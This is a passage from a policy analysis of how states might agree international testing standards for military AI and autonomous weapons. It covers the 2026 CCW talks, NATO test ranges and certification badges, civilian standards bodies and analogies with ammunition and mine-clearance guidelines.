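Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol and said that another mandate merely to deliberate would solve nothing. South Africa also asked for a clear negotiating mandate. Switzerland wanted a legally binding instrument but would accept one that mixed binding and non-binding parts. In March, Belgium had given a military reason for rules, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Its delegate said that commanders will be held to account when an autonomous weapon goes wrong, so they demand weapons with predictable and controllable effects. Commanders who want such weapons also have good reason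 to want thorough tests.

France and India were in between. France could accept treaty negotiations but was ready to work on any mandate that would win consensus. India preferred to continue deliberating and suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. On testing, the French, Indian and American suggestions fit together fairly well, since states could discuss test methods in technical subgroups and describe what they do in practice in national exchanges.

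### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The parties' review conference met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states that considered the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist.

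Those numbers weren't enough under the consensus rule. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed over the last two days. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Friday afternoon it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m.

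The parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to do so, and the parties will decide afterwards whether the result should be a binding protocol. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, blames Russia and the United States. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions, and that Russia raised procedural objections and said existing law was enough.

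The conference's Swiss president called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, which sounds firmer than the agreed text.

The decision leaves nearly everything about testing open. The experts could write a detailed clause on test methods, keep the general one or drop it. States would have a legal duty to test only if the clause said "must" rather than "should" and the document as a whole were legally binding. Russia and the United States could each block either condition, because decisions require consensus.

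### Common ground and gaps

Governments that disagree about a treaty have accepted some of the same ideas about testing. They agree that the state that owns a system is responsible for testing it and should know how it behaves in the circumstances where it will operate. The main texts differ more on which systems they cover and what states should do once a system changes.

| | Political Declaration, 2023 | Pathways to Action, 2026 | CCW experts' report, September 2026 |
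|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | All military AI | All military AI | Lethal autonomous weapons |
| What the state should know | That the system is safe, secure and effective within well-defined uses | That it has passed tests for defined uses | That people can understand its effects in different circumstances |
| After the system changes | Check that safety features still work | Update the risk assessment | Review of modifications left for later talks |

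The CCW report doesn't cover software that proposes targets to a headquarters if an officer approves each attack, even if the officer has ten seconds to do so. The two broader texts do cover such software, but the United States and China, which are both investing heavily in military AI, haven't endorsed the newer one.

None of the texts contains a pass mark, a minimum number of trials or a common test method. None requires the testers to be independent of the programme or the manufacturer, so a company could test its own weapon and a government could accept the result. The texts don't specify how large a software change should trigger a new test. They also don't require a state to show its results to anyone abroad, and they give other states no way to check that the tests took place.

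Each government therefore decides for itself what words such as "robust" and "rigorous" mean. If one government flew a new drone ten times without a failure and called that rigorous, it would have shown a reliability of about 74%, and no other endorsing state could cite a numerical threshold that it had failed to meet.

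## Who could write a multilateral standard, and what could it contain?

Governments have not endorsed a common test method, but some allies already test on one another's ranges, and NATO members have begun to buy from a shared list of products. A wider standard would probably develop from these arrangements or from the civilian standards that engineers in rival countries already use.

### What allies already share

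The United States and its partners use each other's test ranges under international test and evaluation agreements. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021) lists 11 countries with bilateral agreements and a joint agreement among the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence). Each country pays for the range time it uses, so none has to fund a joint facility. For example, a brigade that needs to test a drone in snow could rent a Norwegian range for two weeks instead of waiting for winter at home. The agreements also let countries exchange test data and post staff to each other's sites.

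Stanley-Lockman thinks this suits AI, because success on an unfamiliar range is stronger evidence that a system works than success only where its developers tuned it. But in 2021 Japan, South Korea and India had no such agreement with the United States. Allies may also hold back data that reveals their systems' faults, and contractors often own the data that testers need.

AUKUS, the security partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, has held joint trials of AI. In April 2023 the three countries sent a mixed swarm of drones and ground vehicles to find armoured vehicles at Upavon in southern England. The teams swapped recognition models between countries and retrained them in flight. Because of the retraining, the results don't describe any single version of the models. In a later trial in South Australia, the teams attacked robotic vehicles with jamming, lasers and interference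 with their positioning. The governments presented both trials as demonstrations and didn't publish failure rates.

NATO is building the largest shared testing system. According to NATO's *Innovation and technology*, the alliance's start-up accelerator has a network of 182 test centres in 28 countries, and six allies are setting up "Innovation Ranges" for new equipment. In March 2026, the Latvian range held what NATO (2026) called its first TEVV campaign, on drones and systems that shoot them down or jam them.

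The ranges are meant to give allies a common way to compare counter-drone systems. UK Defence Journal's *The NATO Innovation Badge* explains that allies lack a reliable one, so they often rely on vendors' demonstrations or on national tests held under different conditions. NATO's badge is for products that have gone through agreed tests. A NATO official quoted in UK Defence Journal's *NATO races to build counter drone marketplace* called it an assurance from a trusted party and "not a certification". Observers from another range are supposed to watch each test to keep methods consistent.

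A badge covers only the configuration that the range tested, and significant changes require a new test. When the official spoke, shortly before the range's second campaign, governments were still negotiating how large a change had to be to count as significant. The UN experts on autonomous weapons left the same question for later, but NATO needs an answer soon because companies want to sell their products. NATO opened its counter-drone marketplace in November (NATO, 2026). The Brussels Times' *NATO launches counter-drone tech marketplace to fast-track new defence capacities* (2026) reports that members can buy 16 systems from five companies there without a further tender.

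### What it takes to accept another state's results

Renting another country's test range is much easier than accepting its test results. Suppose Latvia has tested a drone and the Netherlands wants to buy it without repeating the tests. Dutch officials need to know which version the Latvians tested, in what conditions and against what pass mark. They also need to know whether the testers were competent and free to fail the drone.

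European military aviation authorities have worked on this problem since 2008, when the European Defence Agency set up a forum to harmonise their rules. They wrote common airworthiness requirements for design, production, maintenance and training, which bind nobody until a state puts them into its own regulations. One authority can then recognise another:

1. The authority seeking recognition answers a standard set of questions about its legal powers, staff, independence and methods.
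2. The other authority checks the answers against documents and may visit.
3. If satisfied, it issues a recognition that states exactly what it covers, such as maintenance but not design.
4. It can then rely on certificates within that scope without redoing the work, though it still decides for itself whether an aircraft may fly.
5. The two tell each other about important changes and review the arrangement from time to time.

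They recognise the people who judge aircraft, so they don't have to start again with each aircraft. The savings for AI could be large. If the Dutch want to show 99% reliability in three kinds of terrain, they need 3 × 299 = 897 flawless missions. If Latvia has already completed the missions in two of those terrains, 299 remain. The Dutch could add 29 missions in each of those two terrains to catch any gross mismatch, for a total of 357.

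Recognition fails when a country receives a product without the evidence needed to certify it. In 2013 Germany cancelled Euro Hawk, a large American surveillance drone adapted for German use, after spending more than €500 million. Officials expected certification to cost about as much again and complained that they hadn't received all the technical documents. The manufacturers disputed reports about the cost. American forces had flown the original model for years, but that record could not replace the missing documents.

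A shared standard would be harder to write for AI than for aircraft, for two reasons. First, a detector's recall in Latvia may not carry over to the Netherlands, whereas a wing strong enough for one country is strong enough for the other. Second, allies disagree about which objects are lawful targets. The United States includes some economic objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil that pays for weapons, and many of its allies don't. A model that marks an oil tanker as a target could therefore pass one ally's test and fail another's.

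### NATO as an author

NATO has test ranges, troops and experience writing standards. Stanley-Lockman calls its standardisation office the largest military standards body. Members already have standardisation agreements on image formats and data links. Stanley-Lockman suggests that new agreements could specify how robust a system must be for a given operation, or require developers to record the lighting in their training images. Countries have found it easier to agree on such standards than to implement them.

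Its record on AI certification is less encouraging. In February 2023 NATO (2023) announced that its Data and AI Review Board had started work on a certification standard for responsible AI, due by the end of that year. NATO's timeline of its technology work, updated in November 2026, lists the project's start but not its completion. The standard was to cover how a team builds and checks a system, rather than the score the system must reach. Under the board's founding document, it would be binding on NATO bodies but voluntary for member states. American officials and NATO also wrote a toolkit for responsible AI together, but Breaking Defense reports that the NATO version isn't public, so outsiders can't copy or criticise it.

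Later plans are similarly voluntary. In the 2024 revision of its AI strategy, NATO proposed a baseline of recommended practices for testing and certification. In the *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), NATO leaders agreed that members should speed up recognition of one another's certification standards "on a voluntary basis" and should generally finish testing and integrating a new product within 12 months.

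NATO does have one way to enforce a voluntary rule. The digital strategy it published in January is advisory for member states but becomes mandatory when they join a shared network for a NATO operation (NATO 2026). A testing standard could work the same way. A country could use any planning agent it liked at home, but would have to show agreed test records before connecting the agent to allied systems. This would not require a treaty, and governments that want the connection would have a reason to comply.

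The allies are also drifting apart on AI. The International Centre for Defence and Security's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that the United States has abandoned many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy and now puts speed first, while Europeans care more about safety and accountability. The official who described the badges, however, said that Washington had been very supportive of NATO's work on innovation. Both accounts may be right, since a government that puts speed first has reason to support a shared test that gets products to troops sooner. The American response to a standard that could delay a product would be a better measure of its support.

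Russia and China won't adopt a NATO standard, but they might use its contents without formally adopting it, as Chinese engineers can already do with American test manuals. In 2021, the NATO official David van Weel hoped that standards shared by 30 democracies would shape industry first and perhaps the wider world later (*NATO's Plan to Grow Trust in Military AI*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

### Civilian standards bodies

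The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have run a joint committee on AI since 2017. American, Chinese and Russian standards bodies belong to it. It has published standards on AI vocabulary, risk management, the measurement of classifiers and the robustness of neural networks.

These civilian standards don't exclude military use. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. But the engineers who wrote them weren't thinking about camouflage, jamming or the laws of war. The EU's AI Act does exempt military systems, so the European standards that support it needn't address them. Defence officials use civilian standards anyway. A European Defence Agency list includes standards for developing civil aircraft and for safety-related electronics. NATO adapted its counter-drone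 tests from a European civilian method after working out which parts suited military needs.

A standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, has come up in the autonomous weapons talks. IEEE 7007 is an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate, written in logic that a computer can check. Engineers can use an ontology to state precisely what they mean by an autonomous robot or an operator and to find contradictions between definitions. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a Brazilian working paper on using the standard as a "building block for confidence building measures". Prestes and Houghtaling (2025), in *Beyond Industry*, note that people now cite IEEE 7007 well outside the settings where technical standards are normally used.

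Brazil's idea has some appeal because the standard is free to read and engineers finished it before diplomats took it up, so no delegation had bargained over its wording to protect a weapon. But it defines terms and contains no test, and IEEE (2021) wrote it "without considering any particular applications". Understanding it also takes some formal logic, which few diplomats know. Much of the dispute over defining autonomous weapons is also political. An ontology can show exactly where a Russian definition differs from an Austrian one, but both governments may have chosen their definitions because of what they exclude.

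Civilian standards take years to develop. IEEE approved the project in May 2017 and published the result in November 2021, and an ISO standard typically takes about three years. The bodies that develop these standards aren't entirely neutral either. In 2019 IEEE, which is based in New York, briefly barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing its papers because of American sanctions.

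Companies supply much of the expertise in such bodies and are also gaining influence in diplomatic talks. *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that useful advice can become undue influence over policies and standards. Although states insist that they alone make the decisions, the paper points out that formal control isn't enough if officials can't judge the advice. For example, a supplier that updates its model every week has a strong interest in a narrow definition of a "significant" change. Governments can resist only if they employ people who know what a small change can do to a learned model. Cuts to government test offices therefore also weaken states in standards meetings.

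### Shared benchmarks

*Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, proposes starting with shared tests instead of shared rules. Experts from interested states would build benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) for uses of AI that affect international security. One might measure whether a language model tends to recommend escalation in a crisis. Another might check whether AI in a nuclear early-warning system works as expected and has safeguards against an accidental launch.

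CSIS acknowledges that states may hide poor results or decline to take part to protect their secrets. That problem is much smaller for the language-model benchmark, because anybody can run it on the commercial models that staffs around the world already use. Chinese testers could check an American result on a downloadable model, but no state will hand over its early-warning software for others to test.

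A benchmark also becomes less reliable over time. If its questions are public, developers can train models on them, deliberately or not. Keeping the questions secret requires someone every side trusts to hold them and write new ones. Even then, a model that gives calm advice in written crisis scenarios may behave differently when it works with a headquarters' tools and data.

### The UN, middle powers, or Washington and Beijing

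The main rival states all sit in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The need for their consent gives the group's texts weight but slows its work. Most delegates are diplomats and lawyers rather than test engineers, and the group's remit covers only weapons. SIPRI reports that a General Assembly committee has also mandated broader dialogues on military AI in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. States could use these dialogues to commission a technical panel.

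Middle powers could move faster. Canada, Norway and others wrote the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines in about 14 months, after UN talks had disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China never joined. The Netherlands and South Korea already lead the REAIM summits. Among the states that endorsed the latest summit text, Turkey exports drones to many countries, and Ukraine has more recent experience of using them in war than almost any other country. If they applied a standard to their own exports, it would also cover systems bought by countries that never attended a summit.

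An American-Chinese arrangement would cover the two states with the largest AI industries, and experts from both have already accepted 22 practices that it could build on. It could contain very little, perhaps an agreed list of terms and a yearly meeting about accidents. But it would depend on the interest of two leaders, and other states might resent a standard they did not help write.

| Possible author | Technical skill | Membership | Speed | Acceptability to rivals |
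|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO | High, with its own ranges | 32 allies | Quick on badges, slow on certification | Low |
| ISO/IEC | High on software, low on combat | Most countries | About three years per standard | High for vocabulary and methods |
| IEEE | High on software, low on combat | Engineers and companies worldwide | More than four years for IEEE 7007 | Fairly high |
| UN expert group | Mostly legal and diplomatic | 128 parties to the convention | 2028 at the earliest | High, since each can block the text |
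| Middle powers | High in a few states | Whoever joins | Perhaps a year or two | Low at first |
| United States and China | Very high | Two | Depends on the leaders | High between them, uncertain elsewhere |

No single organization does well on every criterion, so it makes sense to divide the work. ISO and IEC could supply the vocabulary and measurement methods, and a technical panel with a UN mandate could add the parts specific to war. NATO and the middle powers could test the clauses on real products during the negotiations.

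### Lessons from ammunition depots and minefields

Engineers have written voluntary international standards for weapons before. Old ammunition becomes unstable, and badly run depots can explode. In March 2008, an explosion at Gërdec in Albania killed 26 people. Later that year, a UN group of governmental experts recommended technical guidelines for managing ammunition. Specialists wrote the International Ammunition Technical Guidelines, which the UN published in 2011.

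The guidelines have three levels, so a poor army can start with cheap measures, such as separating dangerous stocks, and work up to the standards of a rich one. Governments adopt them mainly because explosions kill their own soldiers and citizens, and because foreign donors and UN advisers use the guidelines when they offer help. In 2023, 12 years after the guidelines appeared, the General Assembly adopted a broader political framework on managing ammunition, and the engineers' earlier work made it easier for diplomats to negotiate.

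The mine action standards began in a similar way. Participants at a 1996 conference in Denmark proposed rules for clearing mines, and the UN issued the first set in 1997 and a much fuller set in 2001. UN agencies, charities, commercial deminers and national authorities sit on the board that reviews the standards. Affected countries adapt them into national standards, and donors write them into contracts, so a demining group that ignores them may lose its funding.

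From 2000, several Western governments and the European Commission ran a joint programme to test demining equipment, and in 2003 European specialists published an agreed method for testing metal detectors. Like the brigade's drone, a metal detector can miss a dangerous object or raise a false alarm.

The comparison fails in some important ways. Publishing a mine detector's weaknesses doesn't change how buried mines behave, but an enemy army would adapt to the published weaknesses of an AI system. Safe storage practices reveal little about how a state would fight. Donors can insist on a standard when they pay for the work, but no donor funds the American or Chinese armed forces. Engineers also understood explosives well when they wrote the ammunition guidelines, while methods for testing AI agents are still new.

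Arms importers could partly take the donors' place. A country that can't afford its own test range can still refuse to buy a drone unless the seller supplies records in an agreed form. Forty buyers who ask for the same documents might have considerable influence, even though one small buyer has little.

### A minimal standard

A first version should contain only clauses that a state could follow without showing a rival its weapons. The last column shows how much governments have already endorsed in existing texts.

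| Clause | Minimum content | Accepted in some text? |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Agreed meanings, in each official language, for words such as "validation", "failure" and "serious incident" | Partly: UN experts agreed what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, but not on testing terms |
| Defined uses | The owner lists the tasks and conditions for which it has tested the system | Yes, in the 2023 declaration and the 2026 Pathways to Action |
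| Documents | The owner records the version, the data, the conditions, the pass mark, the number of trials and every failure | Partly: both texts favour documentation or audit trails, without this list |
| Retest triggers | The owner states beforehand which changes require which new tests | Only in general terms, such as testing throughout a system's life |
| Independent testers | Somebody outside the programme signs the evaluation and can report a failure to a higher authority | No, though some states do this at home |
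| Incident reports | The owner investigates serious incidents and gives affected states the basic facts | Partly: states accept the need for reporting channels, but have no general duty to inform others |

The clause on retest triggers would do the most good, because it addresses the biggest difference between AI and older weapons. It could list the events that always require a retest: a retrained or replaced model, a new sensor, a connection to a new system, a move outside the tested conditions, a serious incident, and the end of a fixed period. The retest could be scaled to the change, as in the ammunition guidelines, from a rerun of the automated tests after a minor repair to a full field trial in a new theatre. If NATO governments settle their argument about badges, they will have a draft of this clause that companies have already tried to comply with.

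Independent testing is harder for small states, which may have only a handful of people who understand the system, all of them in the programme. These states could follow NATO's method and invite an observer from another country's test range. The observer wouldn't have to come from a rival state, and could sign a statement about how the testers worked without publishing the results.

The clause on incidents should require very little at first. After an accident, the government that owns the weapon might confirm the time and place, say whether it has suspended use of the weapon, and promise to keep the records. It could do this within a day, before it knew the cause. If the clause required a full explanation, the government might say nothing for months.

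### Why numbers are the hardest part

A pass mark is missing from the sketch because even well-meaning governments would struggle to agree on one.

The drafters would first have to decide what to count. If a drone examines 500 objects per flight and makes an error on one in 1,000 objects, about 39% of its flights will include at least one error. How hard it would be for a state to meet a given error rate would therefore depend on whether the standard counted objects, flights or attacks, and on how difficult the test pictures were.

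Ammunition experts agreed on a formula for safe distances because blast follows the same physics everywhere, but no such formula exists for a vision model's mistakes. The ammunition guidelines give the safe distance from a store as D = Z × Q^(1/3), where D is in metres, Q is the quantity of explosive in kilograms, and Z depends on what needs protecting. For ordinary inhabited buildings, Z is 22.2, so a store of 8,000 kilograms should be 444 metres away.

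The 1997 mine clearance standards included a success rate of 99.6%, which was almost impossible to check because nobody knew how many mines a field had held. The 2001 standards instead require deminers to remove every mine from a stated area down to a stated depth, and inspectors check samples of the ground.

Aviation has the same difficulty with software. Civil regulators expect catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long experience. For software, regulators set standards for the development and testing process instead of assigning a failure rate, and those standards are stricter when a fault would have worse consequences.

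Agreeing on a number would also be politically difficult. A permitted rate of mistaken attacks would look like permission to kill some number of civilians, and few ministers would sign it. A strict limit would be expensive to test. The 2,995 flawless trials needed to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about ten months at ten flights a day, which a small army can't afford and an army at war won't wait for. A lax limit might become the target for every state, including those that now do better.

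A standard can avoid most of this by requiring each state to choose its own pass mark, write it down before the test, and record the number of trials beside the result. Buyers and allies who see the record can work out how strongly the results support a claim of "no failures".

### Would a standard do harm?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have reason to worry that a standard would make bad weapons respectable. A drone can find its targets reliably and still be unlawful, or be used by an army that deliberately attacks civilians. Sellers would advertise a passing result. NATO's plan describes the badges as a "seal of approval" that will raise suppliers' credibility with investors.

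The standard should state that a pass is not a legal opinion and covers only the listed uses. Some salesmen will ignore that, but armies are already buying these weapons, and without a standard they buy them based on a video. Test records also help critics, who can ask, for example, why testers didn't count ambulances separately. A ban on some weapons is compatible with a testing standard for the rest, although governments that oppose a ban may well offer the standard as a substitute.

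Poorer states may instead fear that advanced militaries will write rules only they can follow and use them to shut out competitors. Requiring a large simulator or a dedicated test range would have that effect. Setting requirements at three levels, as the ammunition guidelines do, is a good way to address this, as is paid access to other countries' ranges, if the owners open them beyond their close allies. Poor states also have the most to gain from the clause on documents, because a small importer mostly has to rely on the seller's claims about whether a drone works in the desert, while the United States can test it for itself.
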